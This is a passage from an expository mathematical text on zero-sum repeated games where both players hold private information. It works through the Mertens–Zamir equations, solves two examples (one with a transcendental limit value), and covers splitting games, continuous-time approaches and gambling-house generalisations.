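−M Σ_l √(q_l(1 − q_l)) × √(Σ_t θ_t²) ≤ v_θ − v ≤ M Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √(Σ_t θ_t²).

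For the plain average over n stages, Σ_t θ_t² = 1/n, which gives the earlier estimate. For the discounted game with weights λ(1 − λ)^(t−1), the sum is λ/(2 − λ), so the error bound is of order √λ, the rate in Mertens and Zamir's 1971 paper. A discount rate of λ = 0.01 gives the same bound as a game of 199 stages.

Renault's survey gives the discounted convergence rate as order λ, which looks like a misprint for √λ. Zamir's game rules out order λ. With steps of 1/(2m), player 1's discounted payoff is at least (1/(2m))(1 − 1/(λm²)). For m near √(3/λ) this is about 0.19√λ, which exceeds any fixed multiple of λ when λ is small enough.

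For general weights, Σ_t θ_t² is at most the largest weight, so v_θ converges to v whenever that weight goes to 0. *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* (2014) credits this extension to Cardaliaguet, Laraki and Sorin.

### From games to arbitrary functions

The two equations have exactly one solution for every continuous function u(p, q), even if u is not the non-revealing value of a game. The proof uses the fact that every continuous function is the uniform limit of non-revealing value functions.

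We first show that if two functions u and u′ differ by at most ε everywhere, so do their solutions. This follows because raising every payoff of a game by ε raises both u and v by ε, and raising u anywhere without lowering it elsewhere cannot lower v. The second fact holds because, if u ≤ u′, the solution v for u satisfies v = Cav_p min{u, v} ≤ Cav_p min{u′, v}, so v can serve as f in the game with non-revealing value u′, and the limit value of that game is at least v.

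Now let u be any continuous function, and choose games whose non-revealing values u_m converge uniformly to u. Their limit values v_m also converge uniformly. Taking envelopes, maxima and minima preserves uniform convergence, so the limit of the v_m satisfies both equations for u. Suppose w is another solution for u. If u_m is within ε of u, then w satisfies the inequalities for f and h in the m-th game with payoffs raised or lowered by ε, so w is within ε of v_m. This holds for every ε > 0 once m is large enough, so w equals the limit of the v_m.

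After their theorem, Zamir and Mertens studied the equations in their own right in *A duality theorem on a pair of simultaneous functional equations* (1977). A line of later work studies them without reference to repeated games.

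## Two games solved step by step

A solution to the two equations that Mertens and Zamir published in 1971 is easy to check but hard to find. Whether u lies below or above v determines which player has to disclose information, and so whether v is linear in p or in q. The regions where u is below or above v can't be drawn without knowing v, so the regions and v have to be found together. For the running game, this can be done by hand.

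### What the bounds already settle

Replacing p with 1 − p, or q with 1 − q, does not change the non-revealing value u = −|p* − q*|. Since the equations have only one solution, v has the same symmetry. It is therefore enough to find v on the quarter of the square where p and q are at most 1/2. On that quarter, u = −|p − q|.

Three edges of this quarter follow from earlier results.

- If q = 0, only player 1 has a secret. Player 1 discloses k in full, and v = 0.
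- If p = 0, only player 2 has a secret. Here u = −q* is already convex in q, so player 2 hides l and v = u.
- If q = 1/2 and p is at most 1/4, the maxmin and the minmax are both p − 1/2, so v = p − 1/2 = u.

The bounds also show who has to disclose in much of the interior. On the diagonal p = q, u is 0 and the minmax is −q(1 − 2q), which is negative for q strictly between 0 and 1/2. So u is above v and player 2 has to disclose. When q is below 1/4 and p is above 2q, the maxmin is −q and u = −(p − q) is lower, so u is below v and player 1 has to disclose. For each such q, u therefore equals v at some belief p = f(q) between q and 2q. These beliefs form a curve that starts at (0, 0), and f is the unknown.

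Call the beliefs with p < f(q) player 2's region, and those from f(q) to 1/2 player 1's region.

### Straight lines on both sides of the curve

In player 1's region v is linear in p between two beliefs at which u is at least v. By symmetry these are f(q) and 1 − f(q). At both of them u = q − f(q), so v is constant along the line between them:

v(p, q) = q − f(q) in player 1's region.

In player 2's region, v is linear in q, and one end of each line lies on the curve. We assume that the other end lies at q = 1/2, where v = p − 1/2. For p above 1/4 this is only a guess, which we test with the equations at the end.

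The two formulas agree on the curve because both equal u there. Two families of lines could meet this way on any curve, so this agreement does not determine f. The missing condition comes from the requirement that v be concave in p and convex in q.

At a point on the curve, let a be the slope of v in p on player 2's side minus the slope of v in p on player 1's side, and let b be the same difference for the slope in q.

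1. A small step along the curve raises q by dq and p by f′(q) dq. Both formulas give the same value before and after the step, so a f′(q) + b = 0.
2. As p increases, the belief passes from player 2's region to player 1's. The slope of a concave function never rises, so a ≥ 0.
3. As q increases, the belief passes from player 1's region to player 2's. The slope of a convex function never falls, so b ≥ 0.
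4. The curve rises, so f′(q) > 0. A sum of two nonnegative terms is 0 only if both are, and hence a = b = 0.

So v has no kink on the curve in either direction. This condition, called *smooth fit*, reduces finding f to solving a differential equation.

### The differential equation

At a point on the curve, the slope of v in q on player 1's side is 1 − f′(q). On player 2's side v runs in a straight line from q − f at the curve to f − 1/2 at q = 1/2, so its slope is (2f − q − 1/2)/(1/2 − q). Setting the slopes equal gives

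f′(q) = 2(1 − 2f(q)) / (1 − 2q), with f(0) = 0.

According to this equation, 1 − 2f shrinks at twice the proportional rate of 1 − 2q. Both start at 1, so 1 − 2f = (1 − 2q)², and

f(q) = 2q(1 − q).

In player 1's region this makes v = −q(1 − 2q). At q = 1/8, for example, the curve is at p = 7/32 and v = −3/32.

The formula for f cannot hold all the way to q = 1/2. Player 2's line from the curve at a given q has height −q(1 − 2q) there and −(1 − 2q)²/2 at 1/2. It therefore slopes downward when q is below 1/4 and is horizontal when q = 1/4, where p = 3/8. If the formula held beyond q = 1/4, the line would rise towards 1/2 and meet its mirror image there in a peak, which a convex function cannot have.

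From p = 3/8 on, player 2 therefore splits q between a point on the curve and its mirror image, for instance between 3/8 and 5/8. Then v is constant in q along the line. Smooth fit now requires 1 − f′(q) = 0, and the curve continues as the straight line

f(q) = q + 1/8, from q = 1/4 to q = 3/8,

where it reaches p = 1/2. All along this stretch v = u = −1/8.

### The solution

For p and q between 0 and 1/2, the calculation gives the following function.

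| Beliefs | Who has to disclose | v(p, q) |
|---|---|---|
| q ≤ 1/4 and p ≥ 2q(1 − q) | Player 1 | −q(1 − 2q) |
| q ≥ 1/4 and p ≥ 3/8 | Player 1 if p > q + 1/8, player 2 if p < q + 1/8 | −1/8 |
| All others | Player 2 | p − 1/2 + (1 − 2√(1 − 2p))(q − 1/2) |

Neither player has to disclose on the curve, at p = 0, or at q = 1/2 with p up to 3/8, because u = v there. For the rest of the square, replace p by p* and q by q*. At the prior (1/2, 1/2),

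v(1/2, 1/2) = −1/8,

strictly between the maxmin of −1/4 and the minmax of 0. Mertens and Zamir's error bound for this game is 1/√n, so v_n also lies strictly between the two for every n above 64. With 10,000 stages it is between −0.135 and −0.115.

The derivation included a guess, but the result still holds because only the limit value solves both equations. Checking the equations at three priors illustrates the test.

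**At (1/2, 1/2).** Fix p = 1/2 and let q vary. As q rises from 0, v falls to −1/8 at q = 1/4 and stays there until q = 3/4. Between q = 3/8 and q = 5/8, u is above v and peaks at 0 in the middle, so max{u, v} equals u there and v elsewhere. Its convex envelope at q = 1/2 is −1/8, which equals v, so the Vex equation holds. Now fix q = 1/2 and let p vary. Up to p = 3/8, v equals u. Between 3/8 and 5/8, v is −1/8 and u is higher. So min{u, v} = v, which is concave, and the Cav equation also holds.

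At (1/2, 1/8), u = −3/8 and v = −3/32. Along the line q = 1/8, min{u, v} equals v up to p = 7/32, then follows u down into a valley that ends at p = 25/32. The concave envelope is constant at −3/32 across this valley. Along the line p = 1/2, v is above u near q = 1/8, and taking the convex envelope of max{u, v} leaves v unchanged there.

At (1/4, 1/4), u = 0 and the last row of the table gives v = −1/2 + √2/4, about −0.146. Player 2 splits q between 1/2, with probability about 0.29, and the point on the curve, q ≈ 0.146. The payoffs at these two points are −1/4 and about −0.104, which average to −0.146. This average is the height at q = 1/4 of the chord that cuts off the hump of u along the line p = 1/4. Along the line q = 1/4, v is concave in p and below u up to p = 3/8, so the Cav equation does not change v.

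### How the players disclose in a long game

In the solution, each player reveals part of the secret and neither catches up with the other. At the prior (1/2, 1/2), player 2 moves q to 3/8 or 5/8. The doubts now differ by 1/8, and player 1 loses 1/8 per stage if neither player reveals more.

In the endless game, player 1 could respond to a given strategy of player 2 by lowering the doubt about k to 3/8, which closes the gap. In a long game of known length, player 2 can reopen the gap to 1/8 from (3/8, 3/8) by splitting q into 1/4 and 1/2 with equal chances. If q moves to 1/2, player 1 cannot raise the doubt about k to match it. If q moves to 1/4, player 1 could match it again, but the limit value at (1/4, 1/4) is −0.146, so player 1 does better to accept −1/8.

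The same reasoning explains why player 1 does not fully match the two doubts when it is player 1's turn to disclose. At (1/2, 1/8) the doubt about l is 1/8. If player 1 lowered the doubt about k to 1/8, u would be 0, but player 2 would then disclose more, and player 1 would get only v(1/8, 1/8), which is about −0.100. By leaving the doubt about k at 7/32, player 1 gets −3/32, about −0.094. The remaining gap lowers player 1's payoff at every stage, but it means player 2 has nothing to gain from disclosing more.

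### Where the limit lies between the two bounds

At (1/2, 1/2) the limit is the midpoint of the maxmin and the minmax. This is a coincidence, as other priors show.

| p* | q* | Maxmin | Limit value | Minmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.250 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | −0.125 | −0.094 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | −0.250 | −0.146 | −0.125 |
| 1/8 | 1/4 | −0.250 | −0.192 | −0.188 |
| 3/8 | 1/2 | −0.250 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

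In the last row the limit equals the minmax and is well above the maxmin. The same happens at q = 1/2 for every p* above 1/4 and up to 3/8.

If the two players in the running game exchange roles, so that the payoffs change sign, the limit instead equals the maxmin at the corresponding priors. In *Splitting games over finite sets*, Koessler, Laclau and colleagues (2022) give the solution of this reversed game with all payoffs doubled, and trace the example to a 1981 paper by Mertens and Zamir. In their version, at p = 1/2 and q = 3/8, the maxmin and the limit are both 1/4 and the minmax is 1/2. So no fixed rule, such as averaging the bounds, can replace the equations.

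Each bound always solves one of the two equations, which gives an exact test for when the limit equals that bound. Let w = Cav_p Vex_q u be the maxmin. Since Vex_q u is at most u and at most w, min{u, w} lies between Vex_q u and w. Both Vex_q u and w have concave envelope w in p, so Cav_p min{u, w} = w, and the maxmin solves the Cav equation in every game. By the mirror argument, the minmax always solves the Vex equation. The limit equals the maxmin at every prior exactly when the maxmin also solves the Vex equation.

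### A game whose limit involves the number e

In the running game, v contains a square root, so it can be irrational even when the priors and payoffs are rational. Mertens and Zamir proved in *Incomplete Information Games with Transcendental Values* (1981) that the limit value can even be transcendental in a game whose payoffs and probabilities are all rational. A transcendental number is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, whereas √2, for example, is a root of x² − 2.

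The following game has two types and two actions for each player, and its only payoffs are −1, 0 and 1. The Top row is 0 in every matrix, so player 1 can always get a payoff of 0 by playing Top.

| Types (k, l) | Bottom, Left | Bottom, Right |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |

With p and q again the probabilities of type 1, the Bottom row of the averaged matrix is (q − p, p). Player 1 plays Bottom if both entries are positive and stays out otherwise, so

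u(p, q) = max{0, min(q − p, p)}.

At the edges p = 0, p = 1 and q = 0, u and v are both 0. At q = 1, u is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is concave in p, so v = u there too.

For a fixed q, u rises with p until p = q/2, then falls to 0 at p = q and stays there. When p is large, player 1 should therefore split p between 1, where player 1 stays out, and some smaller belief f(q) at which Bottom is profitable. When p is below f(q), player 2 should disclose, splitting q between 1 and a point on the curve p = f(q). The curve lies between the lines p = q/2 and p = q, so u = q − p on it.

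The same steps as before now give the equation for f.

1. In player 1's region v falls in a straight line from q − f at p = f to 0 at p = 1. Its slope in p is −(q − f)/(1 − f).
2. In player 2's region v runs in a straight line from q − p on the curve to p at q = 1. At the curve, its slope in q is (2f − q)/(1 − q).
3. By smooth fit, these are the slopes of v on both sides of the curve. Along the curve v = q − f(q), which changes at the rate 1 − f′(q). This must equal the slope in p times f′(q), plus the slope in q.

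After some rearranging, the result is

f′(q) = (1 − f(q))(1 − 2f(q)) / (1 − q)², with f(0) = 0.

Dividing by the factors that contain f separates the two variables. On one side, 1/((1 − f)(1 − 2f)) integrates to the logarithm of (1 − f)/(1 − 2f). On the other side, 1/(1 − q)² integrates to q/(1 − q), which contains no logarithm. Therefore

(1 − f)/(1 − 2f) = e^{q/(1 − q)}.

The constant e comes from this mismatch between the two sides. In the running game both sides gave logarithms, which cancelled and left a polynomial. Here p rises along the curve from 0 at q = 0 towards 1/2 at q = 1, and equals (e − 1)/(2e − 1), about 0.387, at q = 1/2.

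With f in hand, v follows from the straight lines. For p ≥ f(q),

v(p, q) = (1 − p)(2q − 1 + (1 − q)e^{−q/(1 − q)}),

and for p ≤ f(q),

v(p, q) = p − (1 − q)(2p − (1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/(1 − 2p))).

The Cav equation holds for each fixed q. For p up to f(q), v is concave in p and nowhere above u, so min{u, v} = v. Beyond f(q), v is a straight line in p, and u lies below it and touches it at f(q) and at 1. There min{u, v} = u, and the concave envelope replaces u with the line. The Vex equation is similar for fixed p below 1/2. For q up to the curve, v is convex in q and nowhere below u, so max{u, v} = v. Beyond the curve, v is a straight line in q, and u lies above it and touches it at both ends. There max{u, v} = u, and the convex envelope replaces u with the line. If p is at least 1/2, v is convex in q and nowhere below u, so max{u, v} = v, which is already convex.

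At the prior (1/2, 1/2) the formula gives

v(1/2, 1/2) = 1/(4e) ≈ 0.092.

Charles Hermite proved in 1873 that e is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. If 1/(4e) were a root of such a polynomial, clearing fractions would give one for e, so the limit value is transcendental too. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that e^a is transcendental for every algebraic a other than 0, so the limit is also transcendental at every rational prior with 0 < q < 1 and f(q) ≤ p < 1.

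### Why no envelope formula can exist

The values v_n(1/2, 1/2) that converge to this limit are all rational, because each is the value of a finite matrix game with rational entries. The maxmin and minmax at (1/2, 1/2) are also rational. The maxmin is 1/16, because player 1 does best to split p into 1/3 and 1, and the minmax is 1/6.

More generally, the graph of u in any finite game consists of finitely many pieces, each described by polynomial equations and inequalities. Taking maxima, minima, concave envelopes and convex envelopes preserves this property. If the payoffs are rational, a function built from u by finitely many such steps has an algebraic value at every rational prior. So the Cav u formula has no two-sided counterpart, because no finite sequence of Cav, Vex, max and min applied to u yields v in every game. This limitation does not apply to the equations, but only because v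 appears on both sides of them.

In a stochastic game, the matrix changes from stage to stage depending on the players' actions, but both players always know the current one. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the limit values of these games are algebraic when the data are rational. If one player also has private information, the limits can be transcendental again. Sorin showed this in *"Big Match" with Lack of Information on one Side (Part I)* for games in which a single action can fix the payoff of all later stages.

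### The boundary as the real unknown

Mathematicians call this a *free-boundary problem*. The standard example is melting ice, where the temperature of the water depends on where the ice ends and also determines how that edge moves. In a repeated game, the boundary separates the beliefs at which player 1 has to disclose from those at which player 2 does. Since v consists of straight lines, finding v takes only routine algebra once the boundary is known.

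The boundary is easy to find in both games for three reasons. Each player has two types, so the boundary is a curve described by one ordinary differential equation. The far ends of the straight lines lie at beliefs where v was easy to guess, and the variables separate in both differential equations. Even so, the running game needed a change of rule at p = 3/8, where the far end of player 2's line jumped from q = 1/2 to the mirror image of the curve. The function u has no special feature at p = 3/8, so the change could be found only by solving the equation up to that point.

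If one player has three types, the possible beliefs about that player's type form a triangle, and a disclosure can lead to three beliefs instead of two. The boundary becomes a surface, and v may be linear along segments in one part of the triangle and over whole areas in another. A solver then has to guess the pattern of disclosures as well as the position of the boundary. Koessler and colleagues call computing v in general "a very difficult problem".

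## The same equations as a contest over beliefs

The Mertens–Zamir equations contain only u and v, so the search for v in the two worked examples never involved rows, columns or the lottery that draws the types. One can therefore remove types and actions from the game and let the players move the beliefs directly. Rida Laraki and Sylvain Sorin introduced this simplified model, the *splitting game*, in the early 2000s.

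### Moving the beliefs directly

Play starts from publicly known beliefs p and q, and a continuous function u(p, q) sets the payoffs. Every stage has three steps.

1. Player 2 pays player 1 the amount u(p, q).
2. Player 1 chooses a lottery over new beliefs whose average is p. At the same time, player 2 chooses a lottery over new beliefs whose average is q. Staying put is always an option.
3. Chance draws the new p and the new q independently. Both players see them, and the next stage begins.

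In this game neither player has private information. Player 1 moves the marker p and player 2 moves the marker q. The condition on averages is the only feature of private information that the game keeps, and it makes disclosure hard to undo. With two types, for example, a marker that reaches 0 or 1 must stay there.

A short splitting game can have a very different value from the repeated game with the same u. In the running game at (1/2, 1/2), one stage of the splitting game gives a payoff of u = 0, while the one-stage repeated game has value −1/2 because player 2 can use l before player 1 has time to react. This advantage shrinks as the game gets longer, and the values of the two games converge to the same limit.

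### Why the limit solves the equations

The discounted value of the splitting game satisfies

v_λ(p, q) = λ u(p, q) + (1 − λ) max_P min_Q E[v_λ(p′, q′)],

where P and Q are the lotteries and p′ and q′ the beliefs they produce. By the splitting argument, the max-min term is concave in p and convex in q. As λ goes to 0, the term λu vanishes, so any limit w of the functions v_λ has the same two properties.

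Laraki and Renault (2018), in *Acyclic Gambling Games*, give a short argument that links w to u. Suppose player 2 stays at q. As long as u is more than λ below v_λ, player 1's best lottery raises the average of v_λ by at least λ²/(1 − λ). Since v_λ is bounded, player 1 can take only finitely many such steps. They end at beliefs where the average of u is at least the average of v_λ, minus λ. In a splitting game, player 1 can combine all these lotteries into a single one. Letting λ go to 0 gives beliefs p_s whose average is p and for which

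w(p, q) ≤ average of w(p_s, q) ≤ average of u(p_s, q).

If p is a corner, meaning that every nontrivial splitting of p lowers the average of w, then all the p_s must equal p, and so w(p, q) ≤ u(p, q). In the existence proof for the repeated game, the Cav equation came from this same property. The symmetric argument for player 2 gives the Vex equation. Since the two equations together have only one solution, w = v.

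The limit thus depends only on the function u and the rule that neither player can change the average of the belief they control.

### What the players can see

The two models differ in the endless game. In the running example, starting from (1/2, 1/2), the repeated game has a maxmin of −1/4 and a minmax of 0. In the endless splitting game with the same u, each player can guarantee −1/8, so the game has a uniform value equal to v. Miquel Oliu-Barton proved this for all splitting games, and Laraki and Renault later found a shorter proof.

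Player 1 can guarantee v with the reply used in the proof for the repeated game. Player 1 leaves p unchanged where u ≥ v, and otherwise splits it into beliefs where u ≥ v without lowering the average of v. The bounds from that proof still apply, so player 1's average falls short of v by an amount that tends to zero as the game gets longer.

In the repeated game, player 1 must know player 2's strategy to compute q. In the splitting game, q is visible and moves only when player 2 actually discloses information. The gap between maxmin and minmax therefore arises because players in the repeated game do not see how much their opponent's actions reveal, not because they are in conflict over disclosure.

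### A test at the corners

Corners also give a simpler way to characterise v. The usual name for them is *extreme points*. A continuous function v that is concave in p and convex in q solves the Mertens–Zamir equations exactly when it meets two conditions:

- if p is an extreme point of v(·, q), then v(p, q) ≤ u(p, q);
- if q is an extreme point of v(p, ·), then v(p, q) ≥ u(p, q).

The step from corners to the Cav equation gives one direction. For the converse, suppose v = Cav_p min{u, v}. Then v(p, q) is an average of min{u, v} over some splitting of p. At an extreme point, the only possible splitting is p itself, so v = min{u, v} ≤ u there.

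This test does not require computing envelopes. In the running game at q = 1/8, v is strictly concave in p from 0 to 7/32, constant from there to 25/32, and strictly concave again up to 1. The extreme points are the beliefs on the two curved stretches, including their ends. At p = 0, u and v both equal −1/8. At p = 1/8, u is 0 and v is about −0.100, and at p = 7/32 both are −3/32. On the flat stretch v is mostly above u, but the test does not apply inside it because there are no extreme points there.

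The conditions can also be used to prove, without reference to a game, that the solution is unique. Let v₁ and v₂ be two solutions.

1. Among all pairs (p, q) where v₁ − v₂ is largest, take one that is as far out as possible, meaning that the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in p and q is greatest.
2. Suppose p were not an extreme point of v₁(·, q). Then p could split into other beliefs with no change in the average of v₁. Since v₂ is concave in p, its average could not rise, so v₁ − v₂ would be largest at each of the new beliefs too. At least one of them lies further out than p, which contradicts step 1.
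3. So p is an extreme point of v₁(·, q), and v₁ ≤ u at this pair. In the same way, q is an extreme point of v₂(p, ·), and v₂ ≥ u.
4. The largest difference v₁ − v₂ is therefore at most 0. Exchanging the two functions shows that they are equal.

The proof uses only the first condition for v₁ and only the second for v₂. As Laraki and Renault note, v is therefore the largest continuous concave-convex function that meets the condition on p, and the smallest that meets the condition on q.

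### Two sellers and a buyer

In some applications people compete by moving beliefs. In *Long information design*, for example, two designers have payoffs that depend only on the final public beliefs. Koessler and colleagues also study a version with no deadline, in which the designers can release evidence until neither wants to release more. Its value is again the Mertens–Zamir function v, whether the designers move simultaneously or in turn. If they can run any test, there is an equilibrium in which at most one of them discloses anything, and only at the first stage. When only certain tests are available, in some games no fixed number of stages is enough.

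One application has two sellers who demonstrate competing products to a buyer. For example, suppose seller 1's product suits the buyer with probability p = 0.3 and seller 2's with probability q = 0.6. The buyer chooses the product that is more likely to suit, and tosses a coin if they are equally likely. Then u, seller 1's chance of a sale, is 1 if p > q, 0 if p < q and 1/2 if p = q. The value of the long game is

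v(p, q) = p/(2q) if p ≤ q, and 1 − q/(2p) if p ≥ q,

so seller 1 makes the sale with probability 1/4. Seller 1 runs a test that moves p to 0 or to 0.6 with equal chances, and at 0.6 the sellers are tied. Aiming slightly above 0.6 would not help, because seller 2 could then run a similar test to draw level. The buyer learns something but gains nothing, since the best product still suits with probability 0.6.

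The buyer would do better with a deadline and a fixed order. If seller 1 must go first and seller 2, the favourite, goes last, seller 2 can respond to any partial evidence with slightly stronger evidence. Seller 1 therefore tests its product completely, and the product is suitable with probability 0.3. The buyer then gets a suitable product with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, as high as with full information about both products. Koessler and colleagues show that, in this application, the buyer does best when the favourite goes last.

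In *Splitting games over finite sets*, Koessler and colleagues still base the payoff on the final beliefs, but they allow only finitely many beliefs and restrict the lotteries available at each one. Such a game has a value if each player may leave the belief they control unchanged, and two new conditions on a concave-convex function determine that value. The paper also constructs nearly optimal strategies, which depend on the history of play as well as on the current beliefs.

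### Bounding the value one stage at a time

The extreme-point conditions also appear in the operator approach of Rosenberg and Sorin. The approach relies on a simple way to bound v_λ with their one-stage value Φ(α, f), in which the current payoff has weight α. If

Φ(λ, f) ≤ f + δλ

at all beliefs, then v_λ ≤ f + δ. To prove this, let ρ be the largest amount by which v_λ exceeds f + δ, and suppose it is positive. Raising the future payoff by a constant c raises Φ(λ, ·) by (1 − λ)c. Since v_λ = Φ(λ, v_λ) and v_λ ≤ f + δ + ρ, it follows that

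v_λ ≤ f + δλ + (1 − λ)(δ + ρ) = f + δ + (1 − λ)ρ.

The excess is then at most (1 − λ)ρ everywhere, which contradicts the choice of ρ.

An error of δ per unit of weight is therefore harmless, and the important quantity is the rate at which Φ(α, f) changes near α = 0. This rate is the value of what Rosenberg and Sorin call the *derived game*, in which players may use only strategies that are optimal at α = 0. The payoff in the derived game is the current stage payoff minus the expected value of f at the next beliefs.

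Take f = v + h, where h is a small positive function that makes f strictly concave in p. Player 1's only permitted strategies are then non-revealing, because any disclosure would lower the average of f. Player 2 can split q into beliefs q_r at which u ≤ v and the average of v is v(p, q), as the Vex equation allows. The payoff of the derived game is then at most

average of (u(p, q_r) − v(p, q_r)) − h(p) < 0.

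So at each belief, v + h passes the test once α is small enough. To cover all beliefs at once, Rosenberg and Sorin compare two candidate functions at the belief where they differ most, as in the uniqueness proof above.

This method works for both v_n and v_λ, without constructing a reply for either player in the repeated game. It also applies to games without private information, such as *absorbing games*, in which every state except one is permanent once play reaches it. Rosenberg and Sorin prove that v_n and v_λ converge to the same limit in absorbing games even when the players have infinitely many actions, where the algebraic proof for finite games does not apply.

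### Letting stages become instants

Laraki and Sorin describe how a long game can also be viewed as a continuous-time game in which the players can act only at fixed moments. Cardaliaguet, Laraki and Sorin used this idea in 2012 to find the limit for general weights. Let time run from 0 to 1, with a stage of weight θ lasting θ units. Let W(t, p, q) be the value of the payoffs still to come at time t, in the limit as the stages become shorter.

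Suppose p is an extreme point of W(t, ·, q) and player 2 stays at q. Moving p would cost player 1 some future value, so over a short time dt player 1 can earn at most about u(p, q) dt. Hence

W(t, p, q) ≤ u(p, q) dt + W(t + dt, p, q),

and W falls at a rate of at most u. Because the payoffs do not change over time, W(t, p, q) = (1 − t) v(p, q), which falls at the rate v. So v ≤ u at extreme points in p, and the same reasoning for player 2 gives the condition on q.

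Nobody knows in advance whether W has a derivative in t. Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions had invented *viscosity solutions* for this kind of problem. The inequality applies to smooth functions that touch the graph of W from above at a given point, and the opposite inequality applies to smooth functions that touch it from below. These conditions still hold after taking a limit, and they allow only one solution.

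Continuous time is especially useful when payoffs change during the game, because the value is then no longer a fixed function v multiplied by the time left. Suppose only player 1 has a secret, and the non-revealing value is p(1 − p) until time 1/2 and max(p, 1 − p) afterwards. Player 1 should hide the type for the first half and reveal it fully at time 1/2. From p = 1/2 this earns 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8. With constant payoffs, the equations give no such date, because all disclosure can take place at the start.

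Gensbittel and Rainer (2018), in *A probabilistic representation for the value of zero-sum differential games*, extend the splitting game to this setting with two informed players. The belief about each player's private information follows a continuous random path, and that player controls its volatility. The path cannot jump, but a player can approximate a jump by making the volatility large. If the belief starts at 1/2 and moves with volatility σ until it reaches 0 or 1, the expected time this takes is 1/(4σ²), or 1/400 for σ = 10. Higher volatility always brings the path closer to immediate disclosure, so there may be no best path. Because the volatility has no upper limit, the standard differential equation for such games can fail. Gensbittel and Rainer use an equation that includes the convexity conditions as explicit constraints.

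When the types change over time, one disclosure at the start is not enough, even if payoffs are constant. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) studies such games as the stages become very short. The limit value solves a similar constrained equation, and the informed players release information throughout the game.

### Keeping a total for every pair of types

In *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information*, Oliu-Barton takes payoffs rather than beliefs as the main variables. A *differential game* is a game in continuous time in which the players' actions steer a state. Here the state is a list of running totals, one for each pair of types (k, l), of what player 1 would have earned so far if that pair were the true one. Both players can compute every total from the actions they have seen, but neither knows which pair is true. At time 1,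 player 2 pays player 1 the total for the true pair.

Pierre Cardaliaguet had proved in 2007 that differential games with independent private types have a value. The equation for this value applies to transformed functions, called conjugates. Let z_k be a charge that player 1 pays if the type is k. If W is now the value at time 0, with all totals at zero, its conjugate in p is

max_p [W(p, q) − Σ_k p_k z_k].

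If only one belief p achieves this maximum, p is an extreme point of W(·, q), and the equation reduces to W(p, q) ≤ u(p, q). Every other extreme point is a limit of such points, so the inequality holds at every extreme point. Together with the mirror argument, this shows that W = v. The value of the continuous-time game, in which the players do have types and actions, therefore equals the limit value of the repeated game. Oliu-Barton's proof also covers types that are not independent.

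### From beliefs to casinos

Laraki and Renault asked which features of beliefs the equations depend on. In their *gambling games*, each player controls a state, which could be a position or a sum of money. For each state, a *gambling house* specifies the lotteries over next states that the player may choose. The player may always stay put, and nearby states have similar lotteries. Both players see both states, and the payoff at states x and y is u(x, y). A splitting game is the special case in which the states are beliefs and a player may choose any lottery whose average is the current belief.

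The new difficulty is that players may be able to return to where they started. Suppose each player stands on one of six points arranged in a circle and can move one step per stage. Player 1 gets 1 if the players are at most one step apart, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 can stay close forever by following player 2, and player 2 can stay away forever by moving away. The limit value is therefore 1 if they start at most one step apart and 0 otherwise. If player 2 stood still two steps away, player 1 could move one step closer and raise the value from 0 to 1, so player 2 cannot safely stand still, unlike in a splitting game.

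A house is *strongly acyclic* if there is a suitable function φ of the player's state whose average falls under every lottery that the player can reach in any number of moves, or approach as a limit, except staying put. For beliefs, any strictly concave φ will do, for instance p(1 − p) with two types. The uniqueness proof above needed such a function to ensure that moving outward could not lead back. Laraki and Renault prove that if at least one player's house is strongly acyclic, v_λ converges to the only continuous function with these properties:

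- staying put never loses a player any limit value;
- while the opponent stays put, player 1 can reach states where the average of u is at least that of v, without changing the average of v;
- player 2 can do the same to reach states where the average of u is at most that of v.

If both houses are strongly acyclic, these properties are equivalent to a generalised form of the Mertens–Zamir equations.

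### Where convergence fails

A house is *weakly acyclic* if φ must fall only under each single move, rather than under every sequence of moves. In a splitting game the two conditions are equivalent, because a player can do in one move anything that several moves could achieve. In general, whether the limit exists depends on which condition holds.

Laraki and Renault's counterexample has three places, a, b and c. A player at a chooses a number α, then moves to b with probability α, moves to c with probability α², and otherwise stays at a. The same rule leads from b back to a, and a player who reaches c can never leave. If α is small, a player who keeps trying will almost certainly get from a to b before being trapped in c. The house is weakly acyclic because each move carries some risk of being trapped. But that risk can be made as small as one likes, so in the limit a player can travel back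 and forth between a and b without risk, and the house is not strongly acyclic.

Both players move among copies of these places. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 when they are in different places and 0 when they are together. If player 1 alone is trapped in c, player 2 soon joins player 1 there and the limit value is 0. If player 2 alone is trapped, the limit value is 1. For the four positions where neither is trapped, the three properties allow any common value from 0 to 1, so they do not determine the limit.

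The actual value depends on how fast player 1 dares to move. Suppose player 2 may choose any number up to 1/4. If player 1 uses α = c√λ for a fixed number c, the value from these positions tends to

2c/(1 + c)²

as λ goes to 0. This is largest at c = 1, where it equals 1/2. Smaller numbers leave player 1 next to player 2 for too long, and larger ones make the trap too likely. What player 1 can achieve depends on which numbers are available.

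| Numbers player 1 may choose | Limit of v_λ when neither player is trapped |
|---|---|
| All from 0 to 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Only 0 and 1/4 | 0 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on | None |

In the last row, c = 1 is available when √λ is a power of 1/4, and it gives 1/2. When √λ is twice such a power, the nearest choices are c = 1/2 and c = 2, and both give 4/9. So v_λ keeps oscillating between 4/9 and 1/2 as λ goes to 0.

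Mertens conjectured in the 1980s that v_n and v_λ converge in a very broad class of repeated games, but Bruno Ziliotto later found a counterexample with finitely many actions. *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information* (2021) proves convergence for absorbing games in which both players have private information, using a splitting game on a grid. The proof divides the set of possible beliefs into small cells and, at every stage, splits the current belief among the corners of its cell. This gives a stochastic game with finitely many states, which the players observe, and the values of such games are known to converge. The error from using the grid is small compared with the total movement of the beliefs, so the proof only needs nearly optimal strategies that keep this movement bounded.

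## Which number deserves to be called the value

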